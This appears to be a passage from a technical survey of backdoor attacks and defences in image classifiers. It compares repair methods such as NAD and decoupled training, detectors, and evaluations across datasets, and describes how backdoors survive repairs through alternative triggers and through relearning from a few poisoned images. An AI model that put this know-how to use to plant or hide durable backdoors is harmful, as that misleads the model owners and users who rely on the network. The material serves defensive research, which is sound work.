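|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% / 94.1% | 98.6% / 94.3% | 95.6% / 82.1% | 96.2% / 81.0% |
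| NAD | 1.5% / 89.7% | 9.5% / 91.8% | 8.2% / 70.9% | 31.4% / 75.3% |
| Decoupled training | 1.7% / 92.2% | 0.4% / 91.2% | 0.2% / 81.6% | 0.3% / 82.1% |

The "warp" on the ImageNet subset is the pixel-by-pixel jitter described earlier. Decoupled training works on both triggers and lowers accuracy by at most about three points. It also withstood an attack designed against it, which succeeded 99.7% of the time without the defence and 1.0% with it. Its main limitation is that the defender needs the training data and must train the network from scratch, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

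### When is a repair worth its cost?

The results for NAD and the blended trigger on CIFAR-10 show how to weigh the two rates. Out of 1,000 triggered images, the repair stops about 967 from reaching the target class. Out of 1,000 clean images, it causes about 44 additional errors. If every error is equally harmful, and $q$ is the share of incoming images that carry the trigger, the repair breaks even when

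$$44\,(1-q) = 967\,q,$$

which gives $q = 4.4\%$, or about one image in 23. An owner who expects fewer attacks than that would make more mistakes with the repaired network than without the repair.

A successful attack usually does more harm than an ordinary error, though. If it is 100 times as harmful, the repair reduces total harm when more than about one image in 2,200 carries the trigger. These figures assume that triggered images always get their true label when they are not classified as the target class. The ANP results show that this assumption is too optimistic.

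On the ImageNet subset, NAD lowers accuracy by 11.2 points and prevents slightly fewer attacks, so the break-even share for equally harmful errors rises to about 11%. Decoupled training lowers accuracy by less than half a point on the same subset.

### Does a low attack success rate mean that the backdoor is gone?

If a trigger still adds 5 points to the target class's score after a removal attempt, but the correct class leads by 6, its success rate is zero even though most of its effect remains. A slightly stronger trigger, or a different one that shifts the features further in the same direction, could still work. The usual test cannot detect this because it applies only the original trigger at its original strength.

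Abad and colleagues, who estimated the backdoor direction, looked for such alternative triggers. These are small pixel changes, computed separately for each image, that look unlike the original trigger but still make the network predict the target class. The researchers first repaired ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using either NAD or BAN, which can repair a network as well as detect a backdoor, and then compared the success rates of the original and alternative triggers.

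| Trigger in training | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image. A clean network scores about 10% by this measure, so both repairs had almost completely disabled the original patch, blend and warp triggers. The alternative triggers still reached the target class 63% to 87% of the time.

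The paper's introduction reports success rates above 90% after defences, but the detailed results for BAN and NAD are lower. The higher figures come from unrepaired networks and from another defence, unlearning, in which the network trains on triggered images with their correct labels. When Abad and colleagues used alternative triggers for the unlearning, new alternative triggers still succeeded 95.1% of the time on the network with the blended trigger and 99.0% on the one with the warp. These new triggers changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

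### Are alternative triggers ordinary adversarial examples?

Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can also fool networks that have no backdoor, so the results above are evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same changes work less well on a clean network. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean networks, where the triggers failed as expected, but they don't report searching for alternative triggers on those networks.

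Zhu and colleagues did run this control, in a similar experiment. They altered the original trigger by at most 0.05 per pixel value (about 13 steps out of 255), using the same alteration for every triggered image. On repaired CIFAR-10 networks, the altered triggers succeeded at least 98% of the time for blending and 94% for warping, even where the original trigger's success rate had fallen below 1%. The table compares the average over all attacks and repairs with the result on clean networks at the same limit.

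| Network and dataset | Clean network | Repaired networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |

Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't require a backdoor. The repaired ResNet-18 networks were only 9 points more vulnerable than the clean one. On Tiny ImageNet, the gap was 31 points, which is much stronger evidence that part of the backdoor survived. When the tester could only query the network and see its output probabilities, the gap on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 shrank to 3 points (59.9% against 57.0%), but it was still 27 points on Tiny ImageNet.

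This weakens Abad and colleagues' case from CIFAR-10. Their 87.5% for the blended trigger after BAN is close to the 85.0% that Zhu and colleagues measured on a clean network, even though Abad and colleagues had the advantage of tailoring their changes to each image. The limits and training procedures differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Another result from Abad and colleagues also suggests that the alternative triggers use more than the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 before any repair, these triggers succeeded 100% of the time, while the warp itself succeeded only 60.3% of the time.

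The type of backdoor training affects how easily small changes reach the target class. With changes of at most 8 steps, a search aimed only at the target class succeeded at least 97% of the time on the CIFAR-10 networks with patch, blended and warping triggers, but only 22.3% of the time on the one with the input-aware trigger.

Abad and colleagues also measured alignment, meaning how closely the shift in features caused by an alternative trigger follows the backdoor direction. Changes selected partly for alignment had more of it, as expected, but changes selected only for reaching the target class had similar alignment. The researchers interpret this as a sign that different searches arrive at the same backdoor region.

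An ordinary adversarial example could produce similar alignment, because moving along the backdoor direction mainly raises the target class's score. Suppose the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the target class's weights is 0.8. A change that moves the features exactly along those weights, as an efficient adversarial example might, then has an alignment of 0.8 with the backdoor direction, even if it uses nothing the network learned from the trigger. This could also explain why Karayalçin and colleagues found adversarial examples that follow the backdoor direction in a network with a warping trigger. A better test would compare the alignment for the target class with the alignment that the same search produces in a clean network.

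### Backdoors that return after a repair

Relearning gives clearer evidence, because a clean network can go through the same test. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired networks by several methods, including ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST. They then trained each network for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the original trigger and the target label. They used less than 1% as many triggered images as the original attack, which is fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning.

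The backdoor quickly returned in all the repaired networks. The attack success rate rose to an average of about 82% in networks repaired with ANP and 85% in those repaired with FST. Clean networks kept a low success rate after the same training, so the few images used were not enough to create the backdoor on their own. The averages cover patches, blending, SSBA and a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but not warping.

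In one type of repair, Min and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images with the real trigger and correct labels, and the backdoor did not return. Abad and colleagues found that alternative triggers often still worked after similar unlearning. If both results hold for the same network, its alternative triggers may well be ordinary adversarial examples, since the link between the original trigger and the target class appears to be as weak as in a clean network. Min and colleagues encountered this problem when their unrestricted search for small image changes found ones that also fooled clean networks. They therefore added a penalty for changes that fooled the network they had fine-tuned with the real trigger.

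They explain the relapse by mixing the weights of the repaired and backdoored networks:

$$W_a = (1-a)\,W_{\text{repaired}} + a\,W_{\text{backdoored}}.$$

The mixture is the repaired network at $a = 0$ and the backdoored one at $a = 1$. If the trigger starts working again at a small value of $a$, a little training can bring the backdoor back. The durable repair had moved the network further from the backdoored one along this path. Min and colleagues propose path-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a mixture of the two networks and applies it to the repaired one. This kept the success rate low after relearning in many settings, but the defender has to reconstruct the trigger well enough to use it in place of the real one, which is harder for a warp than for a patch.

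Zhu and colleagues tried to measure what remains of a backdoor without retraining. They select the channels with the largest trigger-activated change in the backdoored network and compare their responses to triggered images across networks. If $S$ is the similarity to the backdoored network, which equals 1 for that network itself, the score for one layer is

$$\frac{S_{\text{repaired}} - S_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

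If the repaired network's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.8 and a clean network's is 0.3, the score is (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.71. Averaged over layers, the score is 0 for a clean network and 1 for the backdoored one. This average stayed high after most repairs, even when the attack success rate was near zero. FST scored notably high, probably because it mainly changes the last layer and leaves the earlier response to the trigger intact. SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU scored lower.

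A repaired network may score high partly because it starts from the backdoored network's weights. Its channels therefore still have the same roles, whereas channel 40 in a separately trained clean network may do something entirely different. Still, networks with higher scores were usually easier to attack with altered triggers, so the score gives some indication of the risk.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports a test of this kind on a newer pruning method, IMS. On GTSRB, with 100 clean images per class, altered triggers succeeded less than 50% of the time in half of the cases. IMS was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM and slightly more vulnerable than SAU. The altered triggers that Zhu and colleagues found using only queries succeeded 50.9% of the time on a clean GTSRB network, so a network with a rate below 50% may be no more vulnerable than one that never had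 a backdoor.

Adding random noise to every incoming image offers little protection against altered triggers. Zhu and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the inputs of four repaired networks. At the highest level, the altered triggers still succeeded 57–75% of the time, while accuracy on benign images had fallen to 67–70%.

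## Which methods hold up from one dataset to another?

Most of the detection and repair results so far come from CIFAR-10, and other researchers rely just as heavily on small datasets. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers and found that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

### Fifteen defences on three datasets

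In the same survey, from November 2025, Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The five attacks were BadNets, blending, WaNet, the clean-label attack Narcissus, and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a single pattern computed to mislead the network on many images. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training images and ran every defence without an attack as well. Every defence used the default settings from its published code. The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

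AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 6% of the time on MNIST and less than 2% on ImageNet-1K even without a defence, so the results on those two datasets mainly concern patch, blend and warp triggers.

On MNIST, NAD and PDB were the best defences against both blending and warping. PDB plants the defender's own backdoor during training to counteract the attacker's. Both methods reduced the attack success rate to about 10–18% and kept accuracy between 92% and 99%. I-BAU reduced the success of warping further but lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB reduced the success of patches and blends to 1% or less, with an accuracy of 60–70%.

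Neither method was usable on ImageNet-1K. Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, was the best defence on that dataset. It kept the success rate of patch, blend and warp attacks at or below 0.7%, with an accuracy of about 71%.

The next table gives results at 5% poisoning, averaged over networks and attacks. Each cell contains the attack success rate, then benign accuracy. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part. BadExpert extracts the backdoor's function from the network and uses it to recognise triggered images.

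| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| PDB | 22.0% / 62.2% | did not finish |
| NAD | 20.5% / 61.8% | 50.0% / 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% / 53.3% | 11.0% / 14.4% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% / 38.6% | 4.4% / 1.7% |
| Metasift | 47.5% / 12.2% | 0.5% / 71.1% |
| BadExpert | 87.9% / 82.2% | 69.0% / 76.9% |
| Scale-Up | 78.0% / 61.2% | 87.1% / 19.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 79.6% / 55.0% | 97.7% / 15.5% |

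With neither an attack nor a defence, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. The harder task therefore explains only a small part of NAD's fall from 61.8% to 0.1%. A network that gives the same answer for every image gets 0.1% accuracy on 1,000 classes. Its attack success rate is 100% if that answer is the target class and 0% otherwise, which would explain NAD's average of 50%. NAD's rate was also 50% in the runs without an attack, so it is not evidence of a surviving backdoor. I-BAU's low attack success rate of 4.4% is just as misleading, because the network can hardly classify anything.

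NAD does not always fail on larger photographs. When Huang and colleagues tuned it for each attack on their 30-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy stayed between 71% and 75%. The collapse on ImageNet-1K may therefore come from the default settings or the much larger number of classes. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are.

Metasift did better on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was below 13% even without an attack. This may be because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with an average of more than 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, so a small clean subset could contain too few images per class to learn from.

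The weakest defences on CIFAR-100 mostly preserved accuracy but did not stop the attack. BadExpert did the same on ImageNet-1K, except against WaNet. Scale-Up and spectral signatures lost much of the accuracy on ImageNet-1K and still failed to stop most attacks.

The CIFAR-100 figures for blending and warping should be compared with the attacks' success rates without a defence. Undefended, the warping attack WaNet succeeded only 34–48% of the time, averaged over poisoning rates. Blending succeeded 37–51% of the time on the convolutional networks and 99.5% on the transformer. A defence that leaves WaNet with a 30% success rate has therefore achieved little. In the experiments by Tajalli and colleagues, both triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, so attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength between studies.

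Abad and colleagues summarise the changes between datasets with the Mean Absolute Difference Score. For each experimental setting $e$, they average a defence's attack success rates $r_{e,i}$ over the datasets to get $\mu_e$, then compute

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,D}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \lvert r_{e,i} - \mu_e\rvert,$$

where $E$ is the number of settings and $D$ the number of datasets. If the rates are 10%, 20% and 60%, their mean is 30%, the distances from it are 20, 10 and 30 points, and the score is 20. A low score means that the attack success rate is consistent, even if the defence is useless. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored near zero. But the first two lost most of their accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB did not finish there within the ten-hour limit.

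Results from a single run can be misleading, even on one dataset. In ten repeats of a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half.

They conclude that success on simple datasets does not carry over to realistic ones. The accuracy figures support this for most of the defences. The changes in attack success are harder to interpret, because the averages for CIFAR-100 include two attacks that did not work on ImageNet-1K.

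### Sixteen repair methods on three other datasets

The 2024 evaluation by Dunnett and colleagues covers only methods that repair a trained network. The 16 methods tested include ANP, CLP, NAD, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and SAU. The researchers ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, using four convolutional architectures and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, for a total of 288 attack settings. In each setting, they gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated every repair with ten random selections of images. The evaluation included 122,236 experiments. They tested Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10 because it takes too long with more classes.

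To compare datasets with different starting accuracies, they divide the loss of accuracy by the accuracy before the repair:

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{post}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}}.$$

As a fraction of starting accuracy, a six-point drop is a larger loss on Tiny ImageNet, the harder dataset, than on CIFAR-10. A drop from 94% to 88% on CIFAR-10 is a loss of 0.06, and a drop from 60% to 54% on Tiny ImageNet is a loss of 0.10.

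The same number of clean images per class also gives different totals on different datasets. Two images per class are 20 images on CIFAR-10 and 400 on Tiny ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues gave their repair methods 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, and a method that works with that many may not work with 20.

Dunnett and colleagues found that many methods gave some protection, but their performance varied considerably between settings. Most newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two well-known older ones.

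In both evaluations, a defence's performance depended heavily on the experimental setting. They share no datasets, so this result is unlikely to be specific to one image collection. The later study also gives some support to the finding about newer methods. On CIFAR-100, NAD (2021) was among the best defences, while AIBD (2025) reduced accuracy to about 3%. However, the two studies have only a few methods in common, and the later one includes data filters and image detectors as well as repairs.

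### A certified detector

Both evaluations measure how defences perform against a fixed list of attacks. In 2023, Xiang, Xiong and Li, in *CBD*, proposed a detector that also comes with a mathematical guarantee. If a trigger is small enough and withstands noise well enough, the detector must find the backdoor. They tested it on SVHN as well as GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. (The detector has no connection with another defence called CBD in the 2025 evaluation.)

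The detector looks for one class that dominates the surroundings of images from all classes. For each of the $K$ classes, the defender takes one image that the network classifies correctly and makes 1,024 copies with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel. Let $p_j(x_k)$ be the share of copies of image $x_k$ that the network assigns to class $j$. The detection statistic, called local dominant probability, is

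$$s = \max_j \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_j(x_k).$$

Suppose there are four classes. In a clean network, every noisy copy might keep its original class, so each class has an average share of 0.25, and $s$ is 0.25. In a backdoored network, 40% of the noisy copies from each of the three other classes might go to the target class, along with all the copies of the target-class image. The target's average share is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 4 = 0.55.

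The statistic rises because a robust trigger still works when noise is added, so the network assigns most images near a triggered image to the target class. If the trigger changes the image only slightly, some of these images are also close to the clean image, and adding random noise to it can produce them.

#### Setting the threshold

The defender has no well-trained clean network for comparison, so they train up to 100 substitutes, called shadow models. These have the same architecture as the suspect network but are trained on only a small set of clean images. The defender computes $s$ for each shadow model and uses conformal prediction to compare the suspect network's value with theirs.

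If $N$ is the number of shadow models and $c$ is the number with a smaller statistic than the suspect network, the p-value is

$$q = 1 - \frac{1 + \min(c,\,N-m)}{N-m+1}.$$

The detector raises an alarm if $q$ is at most 0.05. The defender can treat the $m$ largest shadow-model values as outliers, because poorly trained shadow models sometimes have unusually high values. With 100 shadow models and no outliers, the suspect model's value must exceed at least 95 of theirs to raise an alarm, or at least 76 if the defender treats 20 as outliers.

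Removing outliers makes detection easier but allows more false alarms. As the number of shadow models grows, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate approaches 5% if the defender removes no outliers, and 24% if the defender removes 20% of the values as outliers. The proof assumes that shadow models tend to have higher statistics than real clean networks, as they did on all four datasets.

#### The condition for the guarantee

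Let $s^*$ be the threshold that the statistic must exceed. Let $\Delta$ be the largest change the trigger makes to any of the $K$ images, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Let $\pi$ be the lowest share of noisy copies that go to the target class when the trigger is present. The detector is guaranteed to find the backdoor if

$$\Delta < \sigma\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(s^*)\big).$$

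The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Xiang and colleagues used a $\sigma$ of 1.14. If the threshold is 0.5 and at least 90% of the noisy triggered copies reach the target class, the trigger's size can be up to 1.14 × 1.28 = 1.46. If only 60% do, the limit falls to 0.29.

The two whole-image triggers illustrate the two parts of the condition. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an average size of 4.92 for their blend and 1.42 for their warp, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The guarantee would cover their blend in this example only if more than 99.999% of the noisy triggered copies reached the target class. The warp is just small enough for the 90% case, but noise stops it from working, so $\pi$ is too low. A fainter blend could meet the condition with a lower share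 of copies reaching the target class.

#### Results, including SVHN

Xiang and colleagues trained 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks for each dataset. The main test used random pixel patterns with a size of at most 0.75, not blends or warps. The results are the best over a range of settings.

| Dataset | Detected | Guaranteed to be detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% | 98% | 0% |
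| SVHN | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

Detection is clearly weakest on Tiny ImageNet, where the clean networks also had an accuracy of only about 47%, compared with 92% on SVHN.

A second test included blended triggers, with 20 backdoored networks for each dataset. When the detector treated 20% of the values as outliers, it found 95% of these networks on GTSRB, 90% on SVHN and 60% on CIFAR-10. It flagged no clean networks on GTSRB or SVHN, but flagged 25% of them on CIFAR-10. The guarantee covered 35%, 80% and 40% of the blended attacks on the three datasets, respectively. On SVHN, Neural Cleanse found 95% of the blended backdoors, slightly more than the detector, but it also flagged 40% of clean networks.

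SVHN has more images of some digits than of others, so a detector that looks for a dominant class could mistake a common digit for a target class. To check this, Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean networks on equal numbers of each digit and 20 with 4,400 extra images labelled with one randomly chosen digit. The detector's average statistic was 0.445 for the first group and 0.429 for the second, so the imbalance did not raise the statistic.

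The detector doesn't work on WaNet. The researchers trained 20 networks with successful warping backdoors on each of GTSRB and SVHN and found that light noise disabled the trigger with little loss of accuracy. Fu and colleagues likewise found that noise makes predictions on warped road signs unstable. A defender could therefore classify many noisy copies of each incoming image and take the majority class. MIST, which compares a model with an earlier clean version, does detect warps on SVHN.

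### Published results side by side

The table below collects published figures for blended and warping triggers. For images and networks, the first number is the percentage of poisoned ones caught, and the second is the percentage of clean ones flagged by mistake. "Attack left" is the percentage of triggered images still classified as the target class after the defence.

The figures for activation clustering and the critical-layer method come from Jebreel and colleagues, and those for STRIP, Scale-Up and PSBD come from Li and colleagues. Pal and colleagues tested their own masked version of Scale-Up. The Neural Cleanse results for blends come from Xiang and colleagues, and those for warps come from Yang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues measured the figures for NAD. The remaining figures come from each method's developers.

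| Method | Measure | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | images | blend | 100 / 30.7 | 0 / 5.7 | | | |
| Activation clustering | images | warp | 99.2 / 32.4 | 0.4 / 25.9 | | | |
| Critical layer | images | blend | 100 / 1.6 | 100 / 6.7 | | | |
| Critical layer | images | warp | 91.0 / 1.5 | 100 / 6.5 | | | |
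| STRIP | images | blend | 99.3 / 11.8 | 89.7 / 9.3 | | 24.9 / 8.6 | |
| STRIP | images | warp | 5.0 / 10.1 | 3.7 / 10.9 | | 8.7 / 8.2 | |
| Scale-Up | images | blend | 93.9 / 24.4 | 28.6 / 33.7 | | 55.1 / 26.0 | |
| Scale-Up | images | warp | 86.9 / 25.1 | 12.9 / 30.6 | | 44.6 / 25.4 | |
| PSBD | images | blend | 100 / 13.5 | 91.0 / 20.7 | | 91.9 / 10.8 | |
| PSBD | images | warp | 100 / 11.6 | 99.6 / 11.5 | | 95.9 / 8.6 | |
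| Masked Scale-Up | images | blend | 99.9 / 10.4 | | | 97.9 / 0.6 | |
| Masked Scale-Up | images | warp | 87.9 / 11.3 | | | 100 / 0.5 | |
| Neural Cleanse | networks | blend | 60 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 95 / 40 | | |
| Neural Cleanse | networks | warp | 26 / 28 | 72 / 38 | | 38 / 90 (40 classes) | |
| FeatureRE | networks | warp | 90 / 5 | 80 / 0 | | | |
| MMBD with penalty | networks | warp | 88 / 4 | 100 / 14 | | 100 / 12 (40 classes) | |
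| Certified detector | networks | blend | 60 / 25 | 95 / 0 | 90 / 0 | | |
| Certified detector | networks | warp | | not detected | not detected | | |
| MIST | AUC | blend | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | | |
| MIST | AUC | warp | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |
| NAD | attack left | blend | 1.5 | | | | 8.2 |
| NAD | attack left | warp | 9.5 | | | | 31.4 |
| Decoupled training | attack left | blend | 1.7 | | | | 0.2 |
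| Decoupled training | attack left | warp | 0.4 | | | | 0.3 |

PSBD has the most consistent results among the image detectors tested on three datasets, and decoupled training works on both of its datasets.

Defences can do poorly even on a dataset that is easy to classify. Clean networks reached about 98% accuracy on GTSRB in the tests of the certified detector, yet activation clustering catches almost no triggered images on that dataset, and Scale-Up does worse on it than on Tiny ImageNet.

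### Why the figures are not directly comparable

Small differences between rows mean little unless the same researchers tested both methods under the same conditions, and even then the results depend on the threshold. When Xiang and colleagues treated more values as outliers, the certified detector's detection rate for blends on CIFAR-10 rose from 45% to 60%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 25%. For two competing detectors, they chose the threshold that caught the most backdoors at a 5% false-alarm rate. A defender can't do this without knowing which test networks have backdoors.

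The methods also need different numbers of verified clean images. Decoupled training needs none, NAD used 2,500 on CIFAR-10, and the certified detector used 5,000 on three of its datasets to train shadow models. Someone with ten clean images per class could not reproduce most of these results.

The poisoning rate can change how defences rank, because they respond to it differently. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that raising the rate from 0.5% to 20% increased the attack success that remained with spectral signatures from 41% to 95%, but reduced it from 34% to 21% with PDB. No simple correction would therefore make a result at 5% poisoning comparable with one at 10%.

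Results also depend on the architecture. Trap and Replace left an average attack success rate of about 7% on DenseNet-121 with CIFAR-100, but about 51% on ViT-B/16. Xiang and colleagues used a different architecture for every dataset, so the higher detection rate for blends on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 could be due to the network as well as the images. Trigger strength and chance differences between training runs add uncertainty, especially for WaNet.

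### Footprints and defence results

Some differences between defences are predictable from the traces an attack leaves. Tajalli and colleagues tested ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and compared the results with the traces in the image, the features and the network's parameters. The defences were Neural Cleanse, TABOR, BAN, SPECTRE, spectral signatures, STRIP, BTI-DBF, CLP, FeatureRE and I-BAU.

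They first estimated how much of each footprint and defence result the dataset and the attack's original success rate could explain, then correlated what remained. This adjustment is necessary because an attack that hardly works may leave a small footprint and also have a low success rate even after a repair that did nothing.

Defences tended to do better when an attack left a large footprint in the place they examine. As already described, the results of feature-based detectors were linked to feature footprints. Results for methods that reconstruct a trigger in the image were most closely associated with image footprints, and results for pruning and repair with parameter footprints.

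Blending leaves a larger footprint than warping in the image but a smaller one in the parameters. Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks within each dataset on a scale from 0 (the smallest footprint) to 1. In the image, blending averaged 0.62 and warping 0.31, while in the parameters, blending averaged 0.45 and warping 0.69. The two were close in the features, at 0.59 and 0.56. Repairs should therefore work better on warping, as Zhu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. However, Huang and colleagues found that NAD worked better on blending, so the footprints are at best a rough guide to how well a repair will work.

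The same idea could explain why a method fails on a new dataset, since an attack's footprint can change with the images. For example, the blend's silhouette score at 5% poisoning is close to zero on Imagenette, so a detector that looks for separate groups of images would have much less to find there than on CIFAR-10. The correlations do not test this explanation, because they remove the average difference between the datasets. A test would check whether each detector performs worse on datasets where the same attack leaves a smaller footprint.
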